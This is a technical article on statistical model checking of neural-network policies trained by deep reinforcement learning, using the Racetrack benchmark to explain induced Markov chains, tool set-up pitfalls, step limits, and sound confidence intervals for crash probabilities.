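# Statistical model checking of policies trained by deep reinforcement learning, and the visualisation of its results

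## What is checked, and the two ways of checking it

Statistical model checking (SMC) estimates how likely a system that involves chance is to behave in a certain way. A computer simulates the system many times and reports the fraction of simulations that meet a precise requirement, together with a bound on the statistical error. Since 2020, researchers have applied SMC to neural networks that learned to make decisions by deep reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error in which numerical rewards reinforce decisions that turn out well. They can estimate, for example, how often a trained network would drive a simulated car into a wall. Each estimate covers only one starting situation, so an analyst may need thousands of them to assess a whole environment. Much of the work has therefore gone into drawing the estimates as maps and building tools for examining the simulations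 behind a bad value.

### Policies, models and runs

A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each situation. A policy that is a trained neural network is also called a *learned controller*. The network receives a description of the current situation, its output determines the next action, and the cycle repeats.

The policy's environment also needs a model, and the standard one is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) defines an MDP as a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, an initial state, and a function T. For a state s and an action a available in s, T(s, a) is a probability distribution over the next states. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include everything that matters for the future, such as a car's speed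 as well as its position.

An MDP does not specify which action to take. Fixing a policy π removes this choice, so the next state after s follows the distribution T(s, π(s)). The resulting random process is called the *induced Markov chain*. A model checker examines this chain, so every result about a network concerns that network in one particular environment.

A *run* is one simulated execution of the policy, from a start state until it ends or the simulator cuts it off. Its *trace* is the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. A *property* is a requirement precise enough that every run either meets it or fails it, such as "reaches the goal without crashing". "Drives carefully" is too vague to be a property. For a given start state, the *crash probability* is the probability that a run crashes, and the *goal probability* is the probability that it reaches the goal without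 crashing. The two can add up to less than 1, because a car can also stand still or go round in circles until it reaches the simulator's step limit, which was 10,000 in the 2022 experiments.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes step-wise verification, which checks whether a network can choose an unsafe action in a given state, from multi-step verification, which covers what can happen over time. Step-wise methods have more mature tools. But a policy's actions determine which states it meets next, and a policy that is robust at every step can still end in an accident because errors add up over a long run. Checking the probability of crashing or reaching the goal is multi-step verification.

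### The rules of Racetrack

Much of the published evidence comes from Racetrack, originally a pen-and-paper game and later a benchmark for algorithms that solve MDPs. *Tracking the Race Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Gros, Höller and colleagues, 2020) gives the rules in full. A car occupies one cell (x, y) of a grid and has an integer velocity (vₓ, v_y). At every step the policy chooses an acceleration of −1, 0 or 1 along each axis, which makes nine possible actions. The model adds the acceleration to the velocity, then adds the new velocity to the position. The car normally starts on the start line with velocity zero.

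The road is slippery, so with some probability, called the *noise*, the chosen acceleration has no effect and the car continues at its old velocity. Even the best possible policy may therefore be unable to guarantee that the car reaches the goal. The noise was 0.1 in the 2020 comparison of learning methods and 0.2 in most of the 2022 model-checking experiments.

A fast car covers several cells in one step, so the model also has to check the cells in between. It draws a straight line from the old position to the new one and rounds evenly spaced points on it to the nearest cells. The number of points equals the larger of the two velocity components. A car at (0, 0) with new velocity (3, 1) passes through (1, 0) and (2, 1) on its way to (3, 1). If any of these cells is a wall or lies outside the map, the car has crashed. If the car touches the goal line first, it has won and the run ends. An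 older version of the rule based the number of points on the horizontal velocity alone, so a car moving mostly vertically could pass over a wall between two widely spaced points.

Racetrack leaves out nearly everything that makes real driving hard. There is no other traffic, the input includes the car's exact position and speed, and the grid is coarse. But the model is complete, with every probability explicit, and on small maps the estimates can be compared with an exact calculation.

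### Why a high average return is not enough

Most of the Racetrack networks come from deep Q-learning. The designer attaches a reward to each step. In the 2020 version, reaching the goal brings 100, crashing brings −50, and every other step brings 0. The *return* from step t onwards is the sum of later rewards, with distant ones counting less:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and with γ = 0.99 reaching a goal sooner gives a higher return than reaching it later. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and following the policy afterwards. In Racetrack the network estimates nine Q-values at once, one for each acceleration, and the trained policy takes the action with the highest estimate. Training adjusts the network's weights so that the estimates fit the rewards that follow.

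The return combines speed and safety into a single number, so a policy can make up for many crashes by being faster. Suppose a cautious policy always reaches the goal in 40 steps. Its return is 100 × 0.99³⁹, or about 67.6. A faster policy reaches the goal in 20 steps in nine runs out of ten, for a return of 82.6, and crashes at step 10 in the remaining run, for a return of −45.7. Its average return is 0.9 × 82.6 − 0.1 × 45.7, or about 69.8, which is higher than the cautious policy's even though it crashes in a tenth of its runs.

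A heavier penalty for crashing would reverse the order in this example, but it interferes with learning. Gros and colleagues kept the penalty between −50 and −20 in their 2022 experiments because with heavier penalties the networks learned to stand still or drive in circles, and with lighter ones they learned to crash quickly. In the 2020 comparison, training converged very poorly when every step carried a small negative reward. The rewards are thus a compromise that makes training work, and the designer's safety requirement can't be inferred from them.

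Averaging over starting positions hides a different kind of failure. On a map called Barto-big, the 2022 study compared a network after 70,000 training episodes (an episode is one run during training) with its successor after 90,000. The return and the goal probability over the whole map had both risen slightly, but in one area near the start the goal probability had dropped below 0.25. The curve of returns during training, which engineers usually look at, did not show this drop.

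That curve is not even a reliable measure of the return. It reflects actions that the training procedure picks at random to explore, and the network keeps changing while the average accumulates. In *PyDSMC* (2025), Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues compared training curves with separate evaluation runs on Racetrack and other benchmarks, and the curves mostly fell outside the confidence intervals of the evaluations. They also found cases where the curve was accurate enough, but they describe these as rare and say they searched for them.

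The same paper reports both returns and probabilities for networks trained with more recent methods. In an extension of Racetrack with randomly generated tracks, one network had an average discounted return of about 170, a goal probability of 0.84 and a crash probability of 0.08. The return alone is not enough to work out the two probabilities. On a navigation task with moving obstacles, a network had a return of only 0.14, where a quick success earns close to 1, but its estimated collision probability was 0. It reached the goal in about half its runs and often stood still in the others.

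### A braking car, computed exactly

A example small enough to work out by hand shows what a crash probability is. A car on a straight road starts at x = 0 with velocity 2, and there is a wall at x = 4. The policy tries to reduce the velocity by 1 at every step until the car stops. Each attempt fails with probability 0.2, leaving the velocity unchanged. As in Racetrack, the velocity changes before the position.

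If the first braking works, the velocity falls to 1 and the car moves to x = 1. If it fails, the car moves to x = 2 with velocity 2. Every later state branches in the same way, and the crash probabilities come out most easily from the wall backwards:

| Position and velocity | Braking works (0.8) | Braking fails (0.2) | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 3, velocity 1 | stops at 3 | hits the wall | 0.2 |
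| x = 2, velocity 1 | stops at 2 | x = 3, velocity 1 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |
| x = 1, velocity 1 | stops at 1 | x = 2, velocity 1 | 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.008 |
| x = 2, velocity 2 | x = 3, velocity 1 | hits the wall | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36 |
| x = 0, velocity 2 | x = 1, velocity 1 | x = 2, velocity 2 | 0.8 × 0.008 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.0784 |

The car crashes in 7.84% of runs. More than nine tenths of that risk comes from runs where the first braking fails. Braking is the right decision at every step, and no other choice of accelerations would lead to fewer crashes, so a check of single decisions would find nothing wrong.

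### Computing the number and estimating it

The table is a small example of *probabilistic model checking*. A model checker builds the full set of states, writes an equation for each state that gives its probability in terms of its successors' probabilities, and solves the equations numerically. *COOL-MC* (2026) applies this method to trained policies that plan bridge maintenance, using the model checker Storm.

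SMC estimates the same probability by simulation. The program starts the car at x = 0 with velocity 2, draws a random number each time the car brakes to decide whether the braking works, and records whether the car hits the wall. In 1,000 such runs it will count about 78 crashes, give or take eight or nine, so one batch might yield an estimate of 0.071 and the next 0.085. An estimate means little without a bound on its error, so SMC guarantees that the estimate differs from the true probability by more than a tolerance ε with probability at most κ. In the 2022 Racetrack experiments, ε was 0.01 and κ was 0.05.

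There is no reason to sample for the braking car, because its chain has only nine states, counting the crash and the three places where the car can stop. The first method becomes harder to use as models grow, since every combination of variable values is a separate state with its own equation. Barto-big has 30 × 33 cells, and its model already has millions of states. A second car on the same track would roughly square that number. This growth is usually called *state space explosion*.

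Sampling avoids this problem because a simulator only has to store the current state and compute the next one. The number of runs needed depends on the error the analyst will accept and, with some statistical methods, on how evenly the outcomes divide between success and failure, but not on the number of states. Gros and colleagues tested this in 2022 by redrawing Barto-big on finer and finer grids, up to almost 150 million states. The number of runs per starting cell hardly changed, but the computing time per cell rose in proportion to the size of the map because the car needed more steps to get round.

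Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues (2004), in *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking*, compared the two methods by running their sampling tool and PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, on a standard puzzle in which philosophers around a table compete for forks. With 3 philosophers and 770 states, PRISM took 0.4 seconds and the sampling tool took 35. PRISM remained faster up to 20 philosophers. With 25 philosophers and about 10²⁴ states, PRISM took 2,470 seconds and the sampling tool took 531. With 30, PRISM ran out of memory, while the sampling tool went on to 100 philosophers and never stored more than one path at a time. The machine had only 512 megabytes of memory, so the exact point at which sampling became faster matters little today. The pattern has lasted, though, and PRISM now includes a simulator for sampling, which its manual page *Statistical Model Checking* recommends for very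 large models on which normal checking is infeasible.

The exact method can sometimes handle very large models, such as PRISM's with 10²⁴ states, because PRISM stores regular models in a compressed form instead of listing every state. Sampling can also be affected by the size of the model. Hérault and colleagues point out that a run has to be long enough for the property to be observed, and that in the worst case this length grows exponentially with the number of states. In Racetrack, the problem stays small for a competent policy, which finishes quickly, but a policy that circles for thousands of steps makes each run slow to simulate.

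Probabilistic model checking can also leave the choice of actions open and compute the lowest crash probability or the highest goal probability that any policy could achieve. For the braking car, the lowest crash probability is again 0.0784, so the risk comes entirely from the road and not from the driver's choices. SMC evaluates only the policy that produced the runs, so we cannot tell from a poor result whether a better policy exists.

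### Where the methods come from

SMC grew out of two lines of work in the early 2000s. In 2002 Younes and Simmons, in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, used hypothesis testing. The user states a claim with a threshold, for instance that the crash probability is at most 0.1, and the program samples runs of the system until it can accept or reject the claim, with limits on the probability of wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting it. The procedure requires only that sample runs can be generated. The French group around Hérault estimated the probability itself, in work that began in 2001 according to Lassaigne and Peyronnet (2008). The group saw it as an advantage that the number of runs is fixed in advance, whereas the number a sequential test will need is unpredictable.

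Neither line of work was developed for neural networks. Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2020) introduced them in *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, where a trained network makes the choices in an MDP and SMC examines the resulting Markov chain. They called this deep statistical model checking (DSMC) and described it as a straightforward extension of SMC, which is fair because the statistics are the same. The method treats the network as a black box and calls it once per step, so it is hardly affected by the network's internal complexity, which is the main obstacle for methods that reason about the network's weights.

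*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) noted that DSMC still required a formal, executable model of the decision problem, which most benchmarks used to train networks lack. PyDSMC removed that requirement in 2025 by drawing its runs from any simulator that follows Gymnasium, a widely used programming interface for such benchmarks. These simulators produce next states without disclosing their probabilities. That is enough for sampling, but probabilistic model checking needs the probabilities to set up the equations it solves.

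## Connecting a trained network to a model of its environment

A formal model takes more work to write than a simulator, but the same file can then be used to sample runs, do exact calculations on small maps and even train the network. Most of the difficulty is in making sure that every input and action means the same thing in both the network, which comes from a training library such as PyTorch, and the model checker's own description of the environment.

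### Writing Racetrack in JANI

JANI is a file format for probabilistic models that several model checkers can read, including Storm and the Modest Toolset. A JANI model consists of one or more *automata*, each with locations, variables, and edges. An edge leads from one location to others with given probabilities and can change the variables. Two automata can also take an edge together, which lets one pass information to the other.

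*Details of the Racetrack Jani Model appearing in “Deep Statistical Model Checking”*, by Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, describes the Racetrack model, which has two automata. The *vehicle automaton* stores the car's position and velocity in four bounded integers, and uses two Boolean variables to record whether the car has crashed and whether it has reached the goal. Nine edges leave this automaton's initial location, one for each acceleration. The *collision automaton* works out what the car hits on its way. The track is a constant two-dimensional array, and the files for different maps differ only in this array.

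Suppose the car is at (4, 7) with velocity (2, 0), the noise is 0.2, and the policy selects the acceleration (1, 1). With probability 0.8 the velocity becomes (3, 1), and the vehicle automaton sends the start (4, 7) and the end (7, 8) to the collision automaton. With probability 0.2 the velocity stays at (2, 0) and the end is (6, 7). The collision automaton first checks that the end lies on the map. For the faster move it then checks the cells (5, 7), (6, 8) and (7, 8) in the array, stopping at the first wall or goal cell. It returns "valid", "crash" or "goal". After "valid", the vehicle automaton returns to its initial location and waits for the next acceleration. After "crash" or "goal", it enters a location it cannot leave, which ends the run.

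### From model state to network input

The vehicle's state consists of four integers, two for position and two for velocity, but the Racetrack networks take 15 integers as input, including these four. The other eleven are the distances to the nearest wall in eight directions, the x and y differences to the goal, and the sum of the absolute values of those two differences. They all follow from the position and the map, but presumably make learning easier. The program that runs the check has to calculate them exactly as the training program did. For example, if the goal line is several cells long, both programs have to measure the differences to the same cell.

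The inputs pass through two hidden layers of 64 neurons each. Each of these neurons computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, the *bias*, and replaces a negative result with 0. The nine outputs are the estimated Q-values of the nine accelerations. The network has about 5,800 weights and biases, which is tiny by current standards. Gros and colleagues tried a range of designs and chose this one because it was simple and still learned useful behaviour. They trained a separate network for each map.

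### How the simulator queries the network

The simulator in these experiments is modes, the statistical model checker of the Modest Toolset. A simulator for MDPs needs a rule for picking actions, and many tools pick them uniformly at random. Gros and colleagues found that a car driven this way on Racetrack had a goal probability of 0 in most cases, which makes random choice useless as a point of comparison there. They added an option called Oracle to modes. Whenever an action must be chosen, modes passes the current state to an external procedure, receives an action, and draws the next state using the probabilities in the model.

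The Modest Toolset is written in C#, whereas most training libraries work with Python. Training requires highly optimised code, but evaluating a trained network takes only multiplications and additions, so Gros and colleagues exported the weights and biases to a file and reimplemented the evaluation in C# instead of connecting the two languages. Each query took 1 to 4 milliseconds, an overhead they describe as negligible. That is true for a run of 20 or 30 moves, but a single run in which the car circles for 10,000 moves would spend 10 to 40 seconds on queries.

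*On the Connection of Probabilistic Model Checking, Planning, and Learning* (Klauck, 2022) describes a later version that rebuilds the exported network with TorchSharp, which gives C# programs access to the library underneath PyTorch. The speed stayed the same, and the set-up became easier. Using the same library for the arithmetic in both copies of the network should also lower the risk that they disagree. In this version the Oracle option works over a network socket, so an analyst can check any program that accepts a state and returns an action, such as a hand-written controller, in place of the neural network.

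The network controls only one automaton. If another automaton, such as one modelling a second driver, also has open choices, modes picks among them at random with equal probabilities and warns the user. A crash probability of 0.02 with a random second driver is therefore a poor guide to the risk with one who cuts in whenever there is a gap. In the standard Racetrack model, no other automaton has open choices.

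### The induced chain and unavailable actions

The earlier definition of the induced Markov chain assumed that the policy always picks an action available in the current state. A network may violate this assumption, for example by giving its output for "up" the highest value when the lift is already on the top floor. Gros and colleagues therefore call the network an *action oracle*, a function π from states to actions that may return an unavailable action. They call a state s *stalled* if π(s) is not in A(s), the set of actions available in s.

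To keep the chain well defined, they add a failure state ‡ to the MDP. The next state after s then has the distribution P(s), where

P(s) = T(s, π(s)) if π(s) is in A(s),

P(s) = δ(‡) if it is not,

P(‡) = δ(‡).

Here δ(‡) is the distribution that gives ‡ probability 1. A run that stalls moves to ‡ and stays there. Runs rarely stall in Racetrack, because the vehicle automaton has an edge for each of the nine accelerations whenever a decision is due.

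An easy way to avoid stalling altogether is to take the highest-ranked available action. Gros and colleagues decided against this because they wanted to measure the quality of the network, and choosing an unavailable action is a sign of low quality. Training the network never to choose such actions is not simple. They point out that, even for linear classifiers, a hard constraint against unavailable actions leads to a non-convex optimisation problem, which lacks the structure that makes the best solution easy to find.

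Their argument holds when the network will be used as it is. But many controllers filter out unavailable actions before choosing, and the failure state gives the wrong answer for those. Suppose a network picks an unavailable action at some point in 5% of its runs, and the second-best action would nearly always have been fine. The network's goal probability can't exceed 0.95 with the failure state, but it might be 0.99 with substitution. Each number is correct for a different system, so the check should include the filter exactly when the finished product has one.

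The failure state can also lower the crash probability, because a run that has moved to ‡ can no longer crash and so counts as a run without a crash. A network that stalls in its first state has a crash probability of 0, even though a real car that receives an impossible command keeps rolling and could still crash. For any model where stalling can occur, the probability of reaching ‡ should be reported with the crash probability. Gros and colleagues list the risk of stalling among the further properties worth checking.

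### Writing the requirements as formulas

A JANI file can also contain the properties, written in a temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. The two Racetrack properties are

◇ crashed

¬crashed U goal

The symbol ◇ means "eventually", so a run meets ◇ crashed if the car crashes at any point. The symbol U means "until". A run s₀, s₁, s₂, … meets φ U ψ if ψ holds in some state s_k and φ holds in every state before it, so the second formula requires the car to reach the goal without crashing first. In this model ◇ goal would give the same probability, because a crash ends the run before the car can reach the goal. The longer formula is still better, because if the model were later changed to let a car bounce off a wall and drive on, ◇ goal would count runs in which the car crashed and then reached the goal as successes.

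Such formulas are easy to change without retraining the network. Adding a bound, as in ¬crashed U^{≤50} goal, requires the policy to reach the goal within 50 steps. Another possible query is the expected number of steps to the goal, for which each run gives a step count rather than a pass or fail.

### Runs that reach the step limit

The two Racetrack formulas have no time bound, but a simulation has to stop eventually. The limit in the 2022 experiments was 10,000 steps. If a run has neither crashed nor reached the goal by then, both formulas remain undecided, and the software has to handle that run in some way.

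According to Klauck, modes can abort the whole simulation in this case. She added an option that treats a run at the limit as if it had entered a dead end from which the goal is unreachable, and she warns that users should check how this affects their results for each model. The checking functions of Momba, a Python toolbox for JANI models, switch the option on by default, so users can easily use it without having chosen to. The limit seems to have been meant mainly for debugging. A benchmark page for modes describes it as "more of a model debugging feature" to explain a run without any limit.

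The possible bias can be bounded using the fractions of runs that reach the goal (g), crash (c) and are cut off (u), where g + c + u = 1. Any number of the cut-off runs might have reached the goal, or crashed, if they had continued. Apart from the statistical error, the true goal probability therefore lies between g and g + u, and the true crash probability between c and c + u. Treating the limit as a dead end gives g and c as the estimates, the lowest value in each range. This is cautious for the goal probability, but it is the most favourable value possible for the crash probability. Sampling more runs doesn't narrow these ranges, because u does not shrink with the number of runs.

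Gros and colleagues give 100 steps as the maximum episode length for the network with a goal probability of 0.84 and a crash probability of 0.08 on randomly generated tracks. The remaining probability, about 0.08, is for runs that the limit ended. Without the limit, the network's crash probability could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.16.

The size of the bias depends on what the car was doing. A car with velocity zero whose policy picks the acceleration (0, 0) will stay where it is forever, whatever the noise, so counting it as neither crashed nor arrived is correct. For a circling car, the bias may be large. Suppose the car never reaches the goal and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of crashing at each step. It crashes within 10,000 steps with probability 1 − 0.99999^{10,000}, or about 0.095, but if left to run indefinitely it crashes with probability 1. An estimate of 0.095 with a stated tolerance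 of 0.01 would then be wrong by about 0.9, and the statistics would not reveal the error.

The cleanest remedy is to put the limit into the property and estimate the probability of a crash within 10,000 steps. A run that reaches the limit without crashing then fails the property by definition, which removes the bias. UPPAAL, another model checker, builds such a limit into its query language. Its *Syntax of Statistical Queries* defines the bound as a constant that limits time, a cost or the number of transitions. An analyst who keeps the unbounded formula should at least report u. It also helps to know what the tool counts as a step, since one move of the car takes several transitions in a model where two automata exchange messages.

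### Training inside the formal model

In the set-up described so far, the network was trained in a simulator written separately from the JANI model, so any difference between the two affects the result. MoGym, which appeared in 2022, removes this gap by training the network in the formal model itself. Its extension of Momba turns a JANI file into a training environment with the OpenAI Gym interface, the predecessor of Gymnasium, so existing learning algorithms can run on it unchanged. The user specifies the automaton that the network will control and a property that requires reaching certain states while avoiding others. After training, another function passes the network to modes for checking.

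Connecting the network also requires defining its inputs and outputs, and Klauck describes the options. The inputs can be only the model's global variables, the global variables and those of the controlled automaton, or all variables. The outputs can refer to edges by label or by position in the file. Training and checking must use the same definitions. Momba numbers edges by position by default, so reordering the edges in the file after training silently changes what each output does.

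By default, Momba gives a reward of 100 for reaching the goal, −100 for a dead end, −100 for an unavailable action and 0 for any other step. The penalty for unavailable actions discourages stalling during training; the original Racetrack experiments did not need rewards that discouraged stalling. But the dead-end penalty is twice the largest crash penalty in those experiments, so training on Racetrack with the default settings may produce a network that keeps the car still or drives it in circles.

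MoGym makes a large collection of model-checking benchmarks available for training, but according to the instructions published with it, learning may fail on the additional models included there. When the instructions were published, the modified version of modes was not yet part of the official Modest Toolset, so users had to take it from the published archive until a planned integration. The licence allowed only non-commercial use.

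PyDSMC, a later tool by some of the same researchers, does without the formal model. It needs only the two standard functions of a Gymnasium simulator, one to reset the environment and one to advance it by a step. Users can write a property as a short Python function over the recorded run. In the navigation task used by Gros and colleagues, for example, a run contains a collision if its last reward is negative. This saves the work of building a JANI model, but a property that relies on rewards can break without any error message if the rewards change. The simulator also reports whether an episode ended by itself or hit a limit, so an analyst can count the runs that were cut off. Gros and colleagues planned to extend PyDSMC to environments with several agents.

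### Errors in the set-up

A mistake in connecting the network to the model produces a precise estimate for the wrong system. Only some of these mistakes are visible in the results.

| Error | How it shows | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs scaled or ordered differently than in training | Goal probability far below what the training results suggest | Print the input vectors of both programs for the same states |
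| Outputs assigned to the wrong accelerations | The car steers consistently in a wrong direction | Follow one run step by step |
| Random choice instead of the network | Goal probability near 0 almost everywhere | Log the queries to the network |
| Exploration left on | Somewhat worse results everywhere | Query the same state many times and compare the actions |
| Re-implemented network disagrees with the original | Different outputs for identical inputs | Compare all nine outputs on thousands of recorded states |
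| Probabilities of success and failure swapped | Even a good policy crashes in most runs | Recalculate a small case by hand |
| Weights changed after the check | No sign in the results | Store a checksum of the weights with the estimate |

Wrongly scaled inputs can be hard to spot. In a network of this type without biases, doubling every input doubles every output, so the ranking of the actions stays the same. Biases can change the ranking, but perhaps only in some states, so the effect of a wrong scale can look like mediocre training.

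If the random exploration used in training stays on during model checking, with a 5% chance of a random action at each step, a 20-step run contains at least one random action with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. The estimate, like a training curve, then describes a more erratic policy than the one that will be used.

When a network is reimplemented in another language, tiny rounding differences are normal and change the action only where two outputs are almost equal. Swapping the rows and columns of the 64 × 64 table of weights between the two hidden layers is a real mistake, but the program will still run without an error because the table is square. Gros and colleagues report that all neurons replace negative values with 0. If this includes the outputs, several accelerations with negative estimates can tie at 0, and both implementations have to break the tie in the same way.

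The two probabilities are easy to swap because the JANI model's description uses p for the probability that an acceleration succeeds, while the experiments state the noise, which is the probability that it fails. For the braking car calculated by hand earlier, entering the noise of 0.2 as the success probability would raise the crash probability from 0.0784 to 0.8704.

Changing the network's weights is the worst case, because the old estimate may no longer apply but still looks valid. Further training can have this effect, as the drop on Barto-big showed, and so can rounding the weights to run the network on a smaller chip. The archive that Gros and colleagues published with their work contains the final weights and biases and the log files, so that others can tell which network each result belongs to.

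As a further check on small maps, the toolset's probabilistic model checker, mcsta, can use the same JANI file to calculate the exact maximum goal probability that any policy could achieve. If the estimate for a network exceeds this maximum by more than the tolerance, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the two tools are probably working on different models or different properties.

### Networks that take images

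All of this relies on inputs that a program can calculate from the model's variables, but a network that drives by camera needs an image. Gros and colleagues note that the connection then requires a function f from model states to network inputs, so that the chain uses π(f(s)) in place of π(s). The model's states also have to represent what matters in the image, such as the objects and their properties. They left this to future work. One difficulty is that two cars in the same cell at the same speed can produce very different images at noon and at dusk, so either the state has to include the light and everything else that affects the image, or f has to be random.

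Klauck sees a possible shortcut in image segmentation, where one network reduces the picture to a list of objects and a second network makes decisions from that list. The second network then resembles a Racetrack network, and the method applies almost unchanged. However, the estimate would omit the first network's errors unless the model included them as chance events, such as a pedestrian going unrecognised with some measured probability.

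If a simulator draws its own images, nobody has to write f. PyDSMC can therefore work with an Atari emulator, and Gros and colleagues used it on an agent that plays Breakout. They set no step limit, and the games averaged about 26,500 steps. Sampling 10,000 games took 10 hours and 38 minutes.

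## How many runs are needed

An analyst can use *estimation* to find a policy's crash probability to within a tolerance ε, or *hypothesis testing* to decide only whether that probability is below a limit, such as 0.1. Hypothesis testing often takes far fewer runs. In both cases, the analyst chooses in advance how often the answer may be wrong.

### A number fixed in advance

Suppose n independent runs start from the same state, and a fraction p̂ of them crash. The true crash probability is p. The statistician Masashi Okamoto proved in 1959 that

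P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^{−2nε²}.

The same bound holds for estimates that are too low by ε or more, so the probability of an error in either direction is at most 2e^{−2nε²}. Setting this to be no larger than the error probability κ and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/κ) / (2ε²).

Many tools call this the Hoeffding bound, after a later and more general inequality. For ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.05, the values used in the 2022 Racetrack experiments, the bound gives 3.689 / 0.0002, or 18,445 runs. With the braking car's crash probability of 0.0784, about 1,446 of these runs crash.

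The number of runs needed rises much faster with precision than with confidence. Halving ε quadruples it, whereas lowering κ from 0.05 to 0.001 only about doubles it, to 38,005.

The formula assumes independent runs. Gros and colleagues point out that simulation is easy to spread over many processor cores. Doing this can break independence. If two cores start from the same random seed, they simulate the same runs, and about half of the 18,445 results are duplicates that add no information.

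### Why the crash probability matters

Okamoto's bound holds for every p, so it has to cover the hardest case, which is p = 0.5. The outcome of a single run has variance p(1 − p), and this is largest at 0.5. When n is large, p̂ roughly follows a normal distribution with standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, so the number of runs for a tolerance of ε is roughly

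n ≈ 1.96² · p(1 − p) / ε².

With ε = 0.01 this gives 9,604 runs for p = 0.5, 2,776 for p = 0.0784 and 380 for p = 0.01.

The last figure is unreliable because a batch of 380 runs contains fewer than four crashes on average, and about 2% of such batches contain none. For a batch with no crashes, the usual formula for a confidence interval, p̂ ± 1.96·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives an interval of width zero. The analyst would then report with 95% confidence that the policy never crashes, although it crashes in 1% of runs.

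A 95% *confidence interval* should contain the true value in at least 95% of all batches. The fraction of batches in which it does is its *coverage*. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, call a method sound only if its coverage reaches the stated level for every true probability p. They calculated the coverage of several methods for batches of 50 runs and a stated confidence of 90%, and the textbook interval fell short for many values of p. Several popular refinements, such as the Wilson and Agresti–Coull intervals, guarantee the stated level only on average over all p between 0 and 1. This does not ensure adequate coverage for a given policy, which has a single crash probability. For a well-trained policy, that probability lies near 0, where the normal approximation is least accurate.

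### Exact intervals

The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, avoids the normal approximation by working with the binomial distribution directly. Suppose 78 of 1,000 runs crash. The upper end of the interval is the crash probability at which a batch would contain 78 crashes or fewer with probability only κ/2. The lower end is the probability at which a batch would contain 78 or more with probability κ/2. For κ = 0.05 the interval runs from about 0.062 to 0.096. In general, with k crashes in n runs, its ends are

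B(κ/2; k, n − k + 1) and B(1 − κ/2; k + 1, n − k),

where B(q; a, b) is the q-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters a and b, a standard function in statistical libraries. If no run crashes the lower end is 0, and if all do the upper end is 1. The coverage never falls below 1 − κ, and for many values of p it is higher.

The interval's width depends on k, so it is not obvious how to choose n beforehand. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, proved that the interval is widest when half of the runs crash. An analyst can therefore search for the smallest n at which even this widest interval is narrow enough. For ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.05, this method needs 9,701 runs, just over half the 18,445 required by the Okamoto bound. Budde and colleagues recommend this method and advise against using the Okamoto bound for probabilities.

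The two papers disagree about the Wilson interval with a continuity correction. Meggendorfer and colleagues listed it among the methods that are valid for every p. Budde and colleagues, a group that includes all three of them, later classed it as unsound because its coverage drops slightly below the stated level at high confidence when p is close to 0 or 1. There is little reason to take this risk, since with a tolerance of 0.05 and 90% confidence the interval saves only two runs, needing 288 where Clopper–Pearson needs 290.

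### Stopping when the interval looks narrow

For the braking car, about 2,900 runs would make the Clopper–Pearson interval narrow enough, but the analyst does not know this before starting. Recalculating the interval after every run and stopping once its half-width is at most ε breaks the guarantee.

Suppose the true crash probability is 0.01 and the program first checks the width of the textbook interval after 100 runs. The probability that none of those runs crashed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. In that case the interval has width zero, so the program stops and reports a crash probability of 0.

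A Clopper–Pearson interval is never that narrow, but it also shrinks faster when there are few crashes, so the program is more likely to stop when the batch happens to contain too few of them. The 95% guarantee applies when the number of runs is chosen without regard to the outcomes, but here the outcomes determine the number. Budde and colleagues calculated the coverage for a tolerance of 0.05 and a stated confidence of 90%. With repeated checking, the coverage fell below 90% for some values of p with both the textbook and the Clopper–Pearson interval.

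*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result. If checking continues forever at a high enough fixed confidence level, then for some values of p, with probability 1, at least one interval will miss the true value. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which implies that the error of an average exceeds any fixed multiple of 1/√n infinitely often. The paper also surveys seven published algorithms that learn an unknown MDP from samples. Six of them reuse their full confidence at every check, which invalidates their proofs.

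### Sound ways to stop early

The simplest remedy is to work in two stages, which Budde and colleagues describe as sound and better than planning for the worst case. A small pilot batch first gives a rough confidence interval for p, which uses part of the error probability κ. The main batch is then made large enough for whichever value in that interval requires the most runs. For example, if 78 of 1,000 pilot runs crash, the 99% interval ends at about 0.103. With the remaining error probability of 0.04, about 4,000 new runs are enough for any p up to that value, so the total is about 5,000 instead of 9,701.

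An analyst who wants to check more often can divide κ among the planned checks. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) places check i after n·i² runs and allows it an error probability of κ/2^i. With n = 1,000 and κ = 0.05, the checks come after 1,000, 4,000 and 9,000 runs and so on, with error probabilities of 0.025, 0.0125 and 0.00625. The error probabilities of all the checks add up to κ, so the program may stop at any of them. Kueffner and colleagues found that halving the error probability each time gives wider intervals in the long run than letting it fall more slowly, for example in proportion to 1/i².

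A *confidence sequence* permits a check after every run. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (2026) defines it as a sequence of intervals that, with probability at least 1 − κ, all contain the true value. One way to construct it is through imaginary bets. For every candidate value q, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on the outcome of each run, at odds that would be fair if the crash probability were q. If q is the true value, the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/κ is at most κ, a result known as Ville's inequality. The program can therefore discard q as soon as that gambler's wealth reaches 1/κ, and the remaining values form the interval.

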